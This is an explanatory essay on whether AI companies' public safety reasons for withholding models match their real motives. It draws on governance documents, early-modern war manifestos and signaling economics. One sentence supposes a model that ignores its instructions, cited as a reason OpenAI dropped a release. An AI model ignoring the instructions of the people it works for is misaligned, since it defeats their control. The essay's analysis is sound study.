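# Stated safety reasons and actual motives in AI companies' release decisions

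## What it means to ask why a company released or withheld a model

Companies that train the most capable AI models decide whether to sell each one to everybody, offer it to selected customers, hold it back for some months or keep it in-house. They usually explain the choice publicly, often in terms of safety. A release rationale is the reason a developer gives publicly for releasing, delaying, restricting or withholding a model or its details. Outsiders disagree about how much a release rationale reveals about how the company made its decision.

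A company might announce that it is withholding a new model because the model can find and exploit flaws in other people's software. If the model is also so large that the company would have to rent many more chips to offer it to the public, withholding it both protects other people's computers and saves the company money, but the announcement mentions only the danger. Something close to this happened in 2026, when Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general users. Anthropic pointed to the model's skill at exploiting software flaws, as the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported, while its competitor OpenAI told investors that Anthropic was short of computing capacity, according to Adepu's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns*.

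### Belief, weight and difference

Someone who asks whether safety was "the real reason" for a decision may be asking whether the people who gave that reason believed it, whether it carried any weight in the decision, or whether the company would have decided differently without it. People can mistakenly assume that if the answer to one of these questions is yes, the answer to the others is too.

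An invented case shows how a stated reason can be sincere and influence a decision without changing when the public gets a model. In May, Vera Lind, the chief executive of an AI firm, learns that the firm's new model wrote working attacks on a mock hospital network during a test. She is frightened and asks the board to hold the model until the engineers have built better safeguards, which they expect to finish in August. At the same meeting, the head of infrastructure reports that the chips for a public launch will not arrive before October. The board discusses both problems and votes to hold the model, and Lind announces that the firm is holding it back because of the danger. She believes this, and the danger did influence the board's vote. But if the model had been harmless, the public would still have waited until October, because the firm lacked the chips to run it.

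Small changes to the story change the last answer. If the safeguards need until December, the danger alone explains the final two months of waiting. If the firm gives the model to a few security companies in the meantime, the danger may well explain who gets it early, while the chip shortage explains when everyone else does. Withholding a model involves several decisions, about dates, customers, prices and published details, and the same reason can settle one of them and make no difference to another.

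If the danger and the shortage would each have delayed the launch for exactly as long, removing only one of them would have changed nothing. Neither reason then made the difference, by the test of what would have happened otherwise. But it would be odd to conclude that the firm held the model back for no reason, so it makes sense to ask separately whether a reason counted in its decision.

### Motives, justifications and pretexts

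A motive is a consideration that moved a decision-maker to act, whether or not anyone stated it. A decisive reason is one without which the decision would have been different. Lind's fear of an attack was a motive, but it was not decisive for the October date. People often have mixed motives, meaning that several considerations, such as safety and profit, favour the same decision. *Reasons for Action*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a person who hoovers the house early in the morning both because there will be no time later and because the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour.

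Legitimation is a decision-maker's public argument that an act was justified, addressed to an audience whose acceptance matters. The historian Konrad Repgen separated it from motive in his work on war manifestos, in which rulers set out why a war was just. Philosophers draw a related distinction between normative reasons, which favour an act, and motivating reasons, for which somebody does it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. A good reason for the tax is that it may help to reduce child obesity, but some members of the government may also own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks, and may have voted for the tax for that reason. If so, the obesity argument is just as good, but it is not the reason, or not the only reason, the government acted. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* applies much the same distinction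 to an AI company, arguing that Anthropic's actions are quite understandable and that the company is unusual in how it justifies them.

Something can explain why a person acted without being the person's own reason for acting. Othello's jealousy explains why he kills Desdemona, but he sees her supposed infidelity, not his jealousy, as the reason to kill her. Similarly, executives who know their company is short of chips may find an alarming test result more persuasive than they would if they had enough. The shortage would then help explain why they withheld the model, even if none of them treated it as a reason to do so and all of them could honestly deny that they had.

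A pretext is a stated reason that was not a real reason for the decision and that hides the real one. If Lind had thought the test result trivial and cited it to hide the chip shortage from her investors, her announcement would have been a pretext, and a lie about her motives. Her actual announcement was incomplete. How serious an omission is depends on what the audience needed to know, and a customer who planned to buy access in August would have had cause to complain. Her reason was also idle, meaning that it was sincere but had no effect on the October date. Lind may not know this, because she has never had both a dangerous model and enough chips to sell it.

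These faults need different proof. To show that a stated reason is a pretext, a critic has to show something about what the speaker thought. To show that it is incomplete, the critic only has to identify the missing consideration and show that it influenced the decision. Showing that a reason was idle is often hardest, because the critic needs a convincing account of what the company would have decided without it. All three faults differ from plain error, where the company was honest about its reasons but wrong about its model.

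### The documents and their authors

The best-known source of a company's reasons for a release decision is its announcement, either a post on its site or a statement to the press. Companies choose the audience with some care. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI first told one news outlet that it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming model Astra had "critical" cyberattack abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company attributed the resulting slowdown to a rule in its safety policy.

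A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its abilities, tests and safeguards. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer that deploys a new frontier model to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer may do so in a system card, but it does not have to explain how it decided when to release the model or which customers to give it to. Because the duty applies when a model is deployed, a model that a company keeps to itself may never get a system card.

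Safety frameworks are standing policies that list the dangers a company tests for and the safeguards it intends to apply at each level of ability. Anthropic was the first to publish one, and 11 other companies have followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Frameworks help anyone studying motive because they record who has the power to decide.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the final decision on whether to deploy a model. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends a course, but the same person appoints the group's members and may decide without it. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, together with any other context about the model that was "decisive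 in the decision to deploy". This is unusually close to a promise to disclose decisive reasons, but OpenAI reserves the right to redact and makes no matching promise for models it withholds.

Anthropic similarly separates drafting from deciding. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts write a periodic Risk Report. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve it and decide any resulting deployment plans, then send the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that shares in the company's governance. The order changes if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers already pose, because the board and the trust must then approve the report too. Anthropic may redact the public version for reasons that include trade secrets and public safety, but at least 200 employees receive the full text and could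 notice a gap between the public reasons and the internal ones.

Lawyers help shape some of these texts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to meet the baseline requirements of California's law and the European Union's code of practice, and the company's legal department oversees revisions. Anthropic (2026) announced in June that it had submitted a draft prospectus for a share sale. It published the notice under a specific securities rule and added that it was not offering anything for sale.

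The prospectus is written for investors, and its tone is different. It warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the length of its risk section at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. Some of this may be candour, but companies also list risks in a prospectus so that shareholders cannot later sue them for failing to disclose them. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If that reading is right, the company emphasises different things to the public and to investors, and neither account can simply be taken as what its leaders think.

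Interviews and personal posts come most directly from the people who made the decision, but they tend to appear late, often in reply to an accusation, and the people giving them tend to have a reputation to protect. A spokesperson's statement is less direct, because its author may have learned of the decision after it was final.

All these texts raise the question of whose belief is at issue. In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates said many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought the companies' unreleased models could be safely released, according to an Axios report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026). Worried researchers can write a system card with complete sincerity while the executive who sets the launch date has other motives. "The company believed" is shorthand, and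 for questions of motive, the beliefs that matter are those of the people with the power to decide.

### The explanations that compete

When a company holds a model back or restricts it to chosen users, the same six explanations tend to come up.

- The model is dangerous, and the company wants better safeguards, or time for defenders to prepare, before strangers can use it.
- Compute is scarce. Compute is the computing capacity a company needs to train a model or serve it to users, and a company with too little of it cannot offer a large model to everyone.
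- The company fears distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Fewer users means fewer chances to collect those outputs.
- The company wants publicity. A model too dangerous to sell sounds like a very good model.
- The company wants to limit its legal exposure, to lawsuits over harm or to regulators. Withholding a model does not remove every duty: a large developer must still send California summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.
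- The product is unfinished. It may be slow, unreliable or too expensive to run.

A company can have several motives at once, and some are hard to tell apart even in principle. The Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI dropped a planned release in September 2026 over safety concerns. A model that ignores its instructions is both unsafe and a poor product, and an executive who refuses to release it may never have separated the two reasons. Similarly, if a rival copies a dangerous model through distillation, the copy may both reduce the company's sales and create a hazard.

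### Later promises and present dangers

People who read Lind's announcement in May will expect her firm to hold back the next dangerous model too. Suppose that model is just as alarming, but the firm has enough chips to launch it. Readers have some reason to rely on Lind if fear of an attack would have stopped the earlier launch even without a chip shortage. If the firm delayed only because of the shortage, the delay is no evidence that she will give up revenue for safety, however sincere her announcement was.

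This matters more as companies write conditions into their promises. According to GovAI, Anthropic's original framework committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The July 2026 version describes the goals on Anthropic's safety roadmap as "not hard commitments". It also promises that if Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay a highly capable model for safety reasons until it no longer believes the lead is significant. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protections, but it must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and remain more protective than the competitor. People at these companies have to decide whether a lead is still significant or a rise in risk is meaningful. Outsiders have few ways to predict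 those decisions, and the motives behind earlier ones are among the better guides.

Whether a model is dangerous is a separate question from why a company released or withheld it. Outside testers can find out whether the model can break into a hospital's network without knowing anything about Lind's chip orders. A company can cite a real danger to cover a shortage, or sincerely fear one that doesn't exist. When a company's word is the only evidence, its motive affects how much to trust it, because a firm that gains from sounding dangerous has a reason to exaggerate. That suspicion matters much less once independent testers have access.

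California law similarly separates what a developer believes about safety from why it released a model when it did. The law prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it, with an exemption for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Good faith depends on what the speaker believed, but the section does not address whether that belief affected the release date.

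## What historians learn from war proclamations

Between about 1500 and 1800, European rulers who went to war commonly justified themselves in a war manifesto. For some of these wars, historians can compare the ruler's public reasons with treaties, diplomatic reports and private letters. Outsiders who study a recent AI release decision usually have little beyond the company's announcement. Even with the additional sources, historians disagree about how much the manifestos reveal about rulers' motives.

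Rulers had to meet a more settled legal standard than AI companies do today. From the 12th century, theologians and lawyers agreed that Christians could fight only just wars. They treated war as a kind of legal procedure that rulers could use when someone had violated their rights and they had no competent judge to turn to. A ruler who wanted a neighbour's province therefore needed a legal claim to it and had to argue that claim in public.

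Konrad Repgen's *Kriegslegitimationen in Alteuropa* (1985) drafted a typology of the arguments rulers used to justify war. In *Was ist ein Religionskrieg?* ("What is a religious war?"), Repgen explained why he sorted wars by the reasons rulers published and not by the reasons that moved them. He argued that historians can learn from a manifesto how a ruler justified the war to his own supporters, to neutral parties and to the enemy, but not directly why he fought. Repgen compared manifestos to the claims that parties file in court, which are written to win. Readers also can't tell from a manifesto whether the war was just.

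Sometimes the motive and the justification are hard to separate because they share a name. When the Duke of Guelders died in 1538, the Duke of Cleves and the emperor eventually fought over who should succeed him. Both wanted the inheritance, and both claimed a right to it. Repgen pointed out that calling this a "war of succession" describes both what the rivals wanted and the legal ground they gave for using force.

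### Why Repgen started from the justification

Historians since the Renaissance have mostly asked about causes and motives. Repgen thought that they often lack the evidence to answer, because nobody wrote down the key discussions or the papers are lost. He cited a standard history of the period whose author doubted that the surviving sources could ever settle why Pope Paul III joined the war of 1546. Repgen thought the same was true of most wars.

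Full archives would not have solved Repgen's problem either. Well over 500 warring parties took part in Europe's wars between the late 15th century and the end of the 18th. Reconstructing in archival detail how each one decided to fight would take many lifetimes. Repgen did not think a team of historians would do much better by dividing the work. They would need to know the answer beforehand, which is circular, or take it from assumptions outside history, which hands the question to another discipline.

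He also doubted that findings about motives could be compared. A historian gets at a motive by interpreting one person in one situation. To compare it with somebody else's motive, the historian needs a general feature that both cases share, and the close study of single cases rarely supplies one. Published justifications do have such features, because rulers kept returning to a small stock of arguments. Repgen counted twelve, and found that rulers often combined several of them:

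- resisting a universal monarchy, meaning one ruler's dominance over Europe
- putting down a rebellion
- enforcing a right of inheritance
- preserving the balance of power
- protecting trade
- fighting a crusade or a war against the Turks
- forestalling a threatened danger
- upholding rights in matters of religion
- defending one's own subjects against an armed attack
- defending the liberties of the estates, the groups with a recognised voice in government
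- honouring a treaty
- obtaining redress for a wrong

The shortage of labour and the difficulty of comparison are problems for someone surveying three centuries of war. A historian who spends ten years on one decision can ignore both, as can anyone who wants to know why one company withheld one model, but the missing evidence is still an obstacle for them.

Repgen's conclusions are also easy to overstate. He wrote that certainty about motives is rare, but did not call it impossible. He expressly declined to abandon research into motives, and offered his typology as an orientation before the harder work. He called manifestos propaganda, but added that not everything in them is a lie. Even if everything were, he thought, they would still be good evidence of which arguments rulers used to justify a war.

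### Charles V's two reasons

Repgen's main example is the Schmalkaldic War of 1546–47. The Catholic emperor Charles V, allied with Pope Paul III, fought the Schmalkaldic League, a group of German Protestants led by the Elector of Saxony and Philip, Landgrave of Hesse. Nearly everyone calls the conflict a religious war.

Charles officially explained his right to go to war only once, in a declaration dated July 1546 and published early in August, which outlawed the two princes. His lawyers listed only offences that could count as breaches of the public peace. The League had seized the Duke of Brunswick's lands, and Repgen judged that it had a poor legal title to them. The lawyers did not accuse the princes of breaking the empire's religious laws. The declaration presented Charles as an emperor putting down a revolt, as his office required. Later emperors made the same case several times in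 the Thirty Years War.

The pope publicly gave a different reason for the war. In July, Paul III wrote to Catholic governments that the alliance meant to root out heresy in Germany by force of arms, since everything else had failed. He sent the same news to the Swiss Confederation, which had Protestant members, and the Swiss passed it straight on to the League, which annoyed Charles. When the League's leaders declared war on 11 August, they argued that the emperor was about to suppress their religion and that they had a right to strike first. Their claims about his intentions were mostly assertion, and the pope's letter was their best evidence.

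Repgen thought Paul was so open because he wanted to tie Emperor Charles to the policy of Paul's own family, the Farnese. Once the pope had announced a war against Protestants, Charles would find it harder to settle for less. If so, Paul's announcement was meant to influence his ally as well as to explain the war.

In June 1546, after the final decision to attack, Charles also wrote a private letter to his sister Maria. In the translation most often used in Germany, he warned that all the German estates might abandon the faith if he did not act, so he had decided to make war on Hesse and Saxony as breakers of the peace. He wrote that this pretext would not hide for long that the war was about religion, but that it would help to divide the Protestants for the time being.

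Repgen objected that the usual translation, which sounds like a confession, is too free with the last sentence. In his more exact version, Charles wrote that the pretext would not entirely stop the Protestants from thinking that the war was about religion. Here Charles predicts only what his enemies will think, and they could be wrong about his motives, whereas the usual translation has him state as a fact that the war is about religion and expect them to notice. Repgen concluded that Charles was weighing which justification would be the most useful, and did not expressly admit, even in his innermost circle, that his public reason was a mere pretext.

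The correction matters, but much of the evidence still stands. Charles called his public reason a pretext, and he described the danger to the faith before announcing his decision. In a treaty with Bavaria that June, he had promised to make war on those who had left the Catholic religion. Repgen himself wrote that Charles's side fought to make the Protestants attend the church council at Trent and eventually accept its decisions. Religion was very likely one of the emperor's motives. It is less clear whether he also cared about the breach of the peace. The princes really had taken Brunswick, and an emperor could well resent that for its own sake. His public reason was therefore true and may even have been one of his motives, but it left out religion, which probably mattered more to him.

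Maria's letter is better evidence of why Charles chose his public reason than of why he went to war. By accusing two princes of rebellion, he gave the other Protestants an excuse to stay out. One of them, Moritz of Saxony, fought on his side. Someone who had only the declaration of July 1546 would learn about the seizure of Brunswick but not about the religious quarrel.

### What rulers claimed most often

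Repgen complained that nobody had collected the manifestos systematically. *War Manifestos*, by Hathaway, Holste and colleagues, later assembled more than 350 of them, dating from 1492 to 1945. To count, a document had to be public, come from one sovereign, be directed against another, and serve to justify war. These criteria exclude private letters, most rebel proclamations, and declarations of war that give no reasons.

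Research assistants read each document in its original language and recorded every reason the sovereign gave for fighting. The team revised its categories as it worked and met weekly to settle doubtful cases. It did not systematically measure how often two assistants would have classified the same document alike. It thought assistants were more likely to have missed a reason than to have imagined one. Many manifestos are lost, and those that libraries have digitised are probably overrepresented. The percentages below refer to the 332 documents that met all four criteria, including replies to other manifestos.

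| Stated cause | Manifestos that include it | Manifestos that give it as the main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Self-defence | 72.3% | 40.7% |
| Violation of a treaty | 51.2% | 12.0% |
| Injury to life, property or honour | 45.2% | 6.3% |
| Balance of power | 32.5% | 8.1% |
| Inheritance rights | 28.0% | 12.7% |
| Religion | 27.4% | 5.1% |
| Trade | 21.1% | 4.2% |
| Protection of people in other states | 19.0% | 3.6% |
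| Diplomatic relations | 16.0% | 0.9% |
| Unpaid debts | 5.1% | 0% |

The average manifesto gives nearly four separate causes for war, not counting general appeals to the law of nations. Listing several makes legal sense, since a case with four grounds can survive the loss of one. But it makes motives harder to identify, because a ruler who lists four causes hasn't revealed which of them he would have fought for alone. The column of main reasons helps only partly, because it records the cause the ruler presented as most important, and he could choose that with his readers in mind too.

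Some of the complaints look trivial today. Peter the Great of Russia justified a war in 1700 partly by the high prices his entourage had paid on a visit to Riga. In 1657, Frederick III of Denmark listed published libels against him among his reasons for attacking Sweden. Such complaints are good evidence of which reasons a ruler could decently give for war, but they don't prove that those reasons motivated him.

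Self-defence also became a more common reason over time, while religion and inheritance became less common. Hathaway and colleagues suggest that wars over inheritance declined along with absolute monarchy, and that religious arguments lost their appeal as populations became more mixed. A count of published reasons can't distinguish a change in what rulers fought over, as in the explanation for inheritance, from a change in what their readers would accept, as in the explanation for religion.

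At one point, Hathaway and colleagues treat stated justifications as motives. They found appeals to the protection of foreigners in about 19 percent of manifestos, and concluded that a similar share of the wars "were waged, at least in part, for humanitarian reasons". Repgen warned against this inference. They are more careful about Elizabeth I of England, who announced in 1585 that she was helping the people of the Low Countries against Spanish oppression. They note that she also feared what a Spanish reconquest would do to the balance of power, and said so publicly. Elizabeth could admit to this self-interested motive because her readers regarded it as a just cause.

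### Why rulers bothered

Absolute monarchs had no voters to fear, and the law let victorious rulers keep their conquests even if their cause was unjust. Hathaway and colleagues offer several reasons why rulers still paid for manifestos. According to the 18th-century jurist Emmerich de Vattel, custom required a public justification. Rulers also needed soldiers and taxes from their subjects. They needed help from other states too, and allies did not have to assist in an unjust war. *War and the use of force in old regime Europe* (2025) likewise describes the doctrine of just war as a tool of alliance diplomacy.

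Hathaway and colleagues add that rulers wanted to ease their consciences. A Catholic king had to confess his sins, and manuals for royal confessors treated waging an unjust war as a mortal sin. A king could assure himself that he was acting rightly by working through the conditions of a just war. This suggests that many rulers believed their own manifestos. But the evidence comes mainly from theology and court practice, and it does not show what any particular king thought about a given war. Rulers also did not write the manifestos themselves; the poet John Milton wrote one for Oliver Cromwell. And a king who needs to feel justified may convince himself of a legal claim because he already wants the war.

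Hathaway and colleagues' account centers on the likeness to a lawsuit, which Repgen had noticed earlier. The attacker set out his claims like a plaintiff, and the other side often published a point-by-point reply with claims of its own. A plaintiff may sue because he wants the money, but he has to plead a legal wrong. Similarly, a sovereign might want land because it was valuable, but wanting it was not a valid claim. The legal form therefore kept certain motives out of the text even when everyone suspected them.

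Some of these disputes ended in a settlement. In December 1837, British forces burned the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that had carried men and supplies to rebels in Canada. The United States demanded redress, and the two countries came close to war. In 1842 a British envoy, Lord Ashburton, conceded that his side had violated American territory and regretted that nobody had apologised sooner. The American government dropped the matter after this concession, which is some evidence that its stated grievance was real. But both governments may have settled simply because they preferred peace, which makes the evidence weaker.

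A manifesto's readers could matter as much as its arguments. Lesaffer (2006), in *Defensive Warfare, Prevention and Hegemony*, studied how France and Spain justified their war in 1635, when France openly joined the fight against Spain. On 19 May a French herald rode into Brussels, capital of the Spanish Netherlands, to declare war on the governor, who was the Spanish king's brother. After officials put him off all day, he threw the declaration on the ground in front of an angry crowd and rode home. The document accused the governor of holding the Archbishop of Trier prisoner, although the archbishop was under French protection. A French army of 26,000 men had crossed the border before the herald delivered the declaration.

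Heralds had almost gone out of use by 1635, and Lesaffer argues that the French revived the practice partly to show their allies that they had finally broken with Spain. They named only Spain, to avoid breaking with its ally, the emperor. They also addressed the governor instead of the king, which left them room to deny later that they were at war with the king. These aims have little to do with the archbishop, and can be inferred from how the French delivered the message and whom they sent it to.

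More texts followed, each written for a different audience. Louis XIII issued a long declaration in June, mainly for his officials, and a manifesto in July, mainly for the French public. The governor addressed the inhabitants of the Spanish Netherlands, whom the French and the Dutch had been urging to revolt. In Madrid, the chief minister had a justification drafted for the Spanish king, but the king never published it.

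Both sides maintained that they were defending themselves, even though France had invaded. Lesaffer explains that each government claimed to be defending its rank as a great power and the proper order of Christian Europe, regardless of who had attacked first. Almost any war is defensive under so broad a definition, which may help explain why self-defence is at the top of the table. Historians can learn little about how two enemies' motives differed from a reason that both could sincerely give.

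### How much a ruler could get away with

In *Offizielle Kriegsbegründungen in der frühen Neuzeit*, the historian Anuschka Tischer thought that her colleagues had been too quick to dismiss official justifications as untruthful. Printers often published a manifesto and the enemy's reply in the same volume, so authors had to expect readers who knew the other side's arguments. Ignoring those arguments or contradicting what everyone could see would have been disastrous. Tischer also doubted that governments were skilled enough to manipulate opinion at will, and pointed to the clumsy publicity of the emperor Leopold I. She saw manifestos more as subjective pictures of events than as attempts to deceive.

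Tischer's *Der Wandel politischer Kommunikation im Kriegsfall* includes examples of opponents' texts printed together. One collection from 1528 contains the English and French declarations of war on Charles V and his replies, and appeared in German, Spanish and French. In 1536, Charles's speech against Francis I of France was published with ten other texts, including Francis's answer. According to its full title, this second collection would show readers that Francis alone was to blame for the war. Charles's side could evidently print an opponent's words because it thought they would damage him.

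The risk of exposure also deters false claims about public events more than false claims about motives. Any German reader could have caught Charles out if he had invented the seizure of Brunswick, but nobody outside his circle could check whether the seizure was why he fought. Tischer's argument therefore gives historians good grounds to trust a manifesto's claims about public events, but much weaker grounds to trust its claims about motives.

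She also pointed out that diplomatic letters, which historians usually prefer as sources, were slanted too, even though they were confidential. While ministers were still fighting over policy, they sometimes manipulated the information they passed to each other. A man who wanted war had reason to exaggerate the threat when he reported to his own king. So a private letter doesn't automatically reveal the truth behind the public version, and a historian has to ask what its author wanted from its reader. This also applies to what Charles wrote to his sister, since she was a political ally and he was explaining a decision he had already made.

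Tischer cites Sweden's entry into the Thirty Years War in 1630 as a case where manifestos offer clues about motive. King Gustavus Adolphus published his reasons and deliberately sent his enemy no separate declaration of war. Historians still argue fiercely about why he intervened. In a version that Hathaway and colleagues quote, his writers insisted that he had been "forced against his will to undertake this just war". Another historian, Pärtel Piirimäe, argues that the document was not a war manifesto, because the king did not call his invasion of Pomerania a war.

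Tischer relies here on Diethelm Böttcher, who studied the propaganda on the Swedish side. Böttcher found obvious lies only later, as the war became more extreme, and described the explanations for entering it as strongly subjective. His findings make it less likely that Gustavus Adolphus simply invented his public case. Historians still disagree about what the king wanted in Germany, and neither these findings nor the manifestos settle the question.

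For France in 1635, Tischer mentions a letter in which Louis XIII explained that he was publishing his reasons for war partly to justify himself to his own subjects and to encourage them to contribute to it. Few letters exist in which a ruler states the purpose of his justification, and this one doesn't show whether he believed what he published, how many people read it or what they made of it. The Habsburgs, at least, were unimpressed, and in a reply that year they called the threat of Spanish world monarchy "the ordinary scarecrow that is made to frighten children and weak minds".

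Simon and Brock (2023), in *Transformation(en) der Gewaltrechtfertigung?*, study how arguments about war shape the rules of international politics. They reject the view, which some political theorists would take, that states fight when it suits them and the reasons they give don't matter. A government that invokes a rule to hide its ambitions still confirms that the rule has authority, since it would otherwise gain nothing by mentioning it. The justification also works only if the public finds it believable, so there is little point in offering it when everyone can see that the government is abusing the rule.

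This is a good argument that justifications have consequences, but a much weaker one that they are sincere, because a government only needs to be believed. Simon and Brock also point out that governments speak to several publics and can play them off against each other, so a reason that fails abroad may still succeed at home. This is risky when the publics can talk to each other. Paul III's account of a holy war was meant to please Catholic governments, but by the end of July 1546 the Protestants had it too.

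## How much a stated reason can tell in theory

Readers of an AI company's announcement, like readers of a war manifesto, know that the writer wants to be believed. Economists have worked out that what such readers can still learn depends mainly on how much harder or more expensive it would be for the writer to give the same reason if it were false.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who sends a receiver a message. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both, but the two would prefer somewhat different actions.

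In a hypothetical case, a company knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from 0 to 100, and regulators know only that every value is equally likely. The regulators want precautions that match the danger exactly. The company wants them 10 points stricter, perhaps because strict rules hurt its smaller competitors. If the regulators believed the company, it would report 60 for a model at 50. The regulators would learn to subtract 10, the company would then add 20, and soon the regulators could learn nothing from the number.

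A vaguer message works better. Suppose the company says only "low" for a danger below 30 and "high" for anything above. Regulators who hear "low" set precautions at 15, the middle of that range, and those who hear "high" set them at 65. If the danger is exactly 30, the company wants precautions of 40, which is 25 points from both, so it doesn't care which word it uses. Below 30 it prefers the result of saying "low", and above 30 the result of saying "high", so it has no reason to lie, and the regulators learn which range the danger is in.

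Crawford and Sobel proved that communication in their model always settles into this pattern, in which the sender reveals only a range. Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum* to the paper, found incorrect statements in the proof and repaired it, but the theorem stands. Crawford and Sobel also showed a sense in which talk is more informative when the two sides want more similar things. If the company wanted precautions only 2 points stricter than the regulators did, its messages could distinguish up to five ranges. If it wanted them 25 points stricter or more, they would learn nothing. (These figures assume that each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from what it wants.)

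Learning about motives this way is even harder. The company in the example wants lighter precautions only for a safer model, so it wants to say "low" only when the danger really is low. But a company that wants to look responsible wants the public to think safety decided the matter whether or not it did. If all companies want this and lose nothing by saying it, they will all say it, and nobody can tell from the statement which companies it is true of.

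In practice, false statements about motive do have some drawbacks for those who make them. Executives may dislike lying, or worry that somebody who was at the meeting will talk. Calling a model dangerous may put off customers, and the law penalises some false statements. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) added a second channel to Crawford and Sobel's model, in which the sender is penalised for misreporting. AI companies' interviews and legally required documents are something like these two channels. If an executive keeps telling journalists that safety decided a launch date, but the company never repeats this where a false statement would risk a legal penalty, readers have some reason to discount it.

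Other economists assume that speakers can stay silent but cannot lie. Kartik's later *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this approach to work by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981. Under this assumption, silence can be revealing. A company suspected of a chip shortage would want to prove that it had chips to spare, so people can infer from a lack of proof that it probably doesn't. But real companies also keep such figures from competitors, which makes their silence harder to interpret.

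### Costly signals

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) asks how employers can learn about applicants whose word they have little reason to trust. In its example, an employer can't tell two groups of applicants apart. Members of one group are worth 1 to the employer, and members of the other are worth 2. Anyone can buy education, but a unit of it costs 1 for a member of the less productive group and 0.5 for a member of the more productive group.

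Suppose the employer pays a wage of 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and a wage of 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant who studied would keep 0.5 after subtracting the 1.5 cost of studying, so they do better by taking the lower wage. A more productive applicant pays only 0.75 to study and keeps 1.25, which is better than 1. Only the more productive applicants study, so the employer can identify them by their education, even though education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example. The same happens with any threshold between 1 and 2.

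Education works as a signal here because it costs one group more than the other. If it cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing, however expensive education was. So even if a company gave up a lot of money by withholding a model, the sacrifice is informative only if a company that cared less about safety would have found it harder to make.

Spence counted time and psychological strain as costs, along with money. Education can work as a signal even if applicants don't think of it as one. Similarly, a company's delay can reveal something about its priorities even if the company didn't intend it as a message.

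Job applicants in Spence's model look for work too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, so employers have to rely on a costly signal, education, instead. AI companies announce new models often enough to have reputations to protect, but a lie damages a reputation only if people find out about it. Spence's employers eventually learn how productive each worker is and can correct mistaken beliefs about what education indicates. Outsiders may never learn what motivated a release decision, so they can trust or distrust a company for years without finding out whether they were right.

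### Putting numbers on a statement

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under its rival. It measures how far the evidence should change somebody's mind. The numbers in the example below are invented.

In a hypothetical set of 200 decisions to withhold a model, safety was decisive in 100, and companies cited it in 95 of those. They also cited it in 80 of the other 100, because it is a respectable reason and often a partly true one. Safety was therefore decisive in 95 of the 175 decisions where companies cited it. Knowing that a company cited safety raises the probability that it was decisive only from 50% to about 54%.

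Now suppose that companies also visibly give up revenue in 60% of the cases where safety was decisive and in 20% of the others. That leaves 57 decisions where safety was decisive and 16 where it wasn't, so the probability that safety was decisive rises to about 78%. But if compute is scarce, a company gives up very little by withholding a model that it couldn't have served to many customers anyway. Suppose that companies then appear to give up revenue in 50% of the cases where safety wasn't decisive. That leaves 40 such decisions instead of 16, and the probability is only about 59%.

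| What the observer knows | Safety decisive | Safety not decisive | Probability that safety was decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company withheld a model | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| It also cited safety | 95 | 80 | 54% |
| It also gave up revenue, with compute plentiful | 57 | 16 | 78% |
| It also gave up revenue, with compute scarce | 57 | 40 | 59% |

The company looks equally generous in the last two rows. To know which row applies, an observer needs to find out how many chips the company had, which the announcement may not mention.

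Some of the 80 companies in the second row are not lying. Vera Lind's fictional firm belongs in that row, because her fear of an attack was sincere but the chips were not due until October.

The result also depends on the observer's initial estimate. Someone who initially thought that safety decides only one in five such cases would put the probability at 23% after the statement and 47% after a sacrifice made when compute was plentiful. So two people who agree on how strong the evidence is can still disagree about whether safety was probably decisive.

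These calculations assume that, among companies for which safety was decisive, those that cite safety and those that don't are equally likely to give up revenue, and that the same is true among companies for which it wasn't decisive. This assumption could easily be false, because a company that uses safety as a pretext might visibly give up revenue to make the pretext more convincing.

A more common mistake is to count repeated statements as separate evidence. Suppose ten spokespeople each say that safety was decisive. If an observer treats these as ten independent statements, with the same 95% and 80% rates, the probability rises to about 85%. But if all ten are repeating a line from the same memo, they count as only one statement, and the probability should stay at 54%.

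### Admissions against interest

A company that admits to a chip shortage may worry its investors and give its competitors a selling point, so few companies would admit to one if it weren't true. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a shortage is decisive in half of all decisions to withhold a model, and that companies say a shortage held them back in 30% of those cases and in only 3% of the others. When a company does say so, the probability that the shortage was decisive is about 91%.

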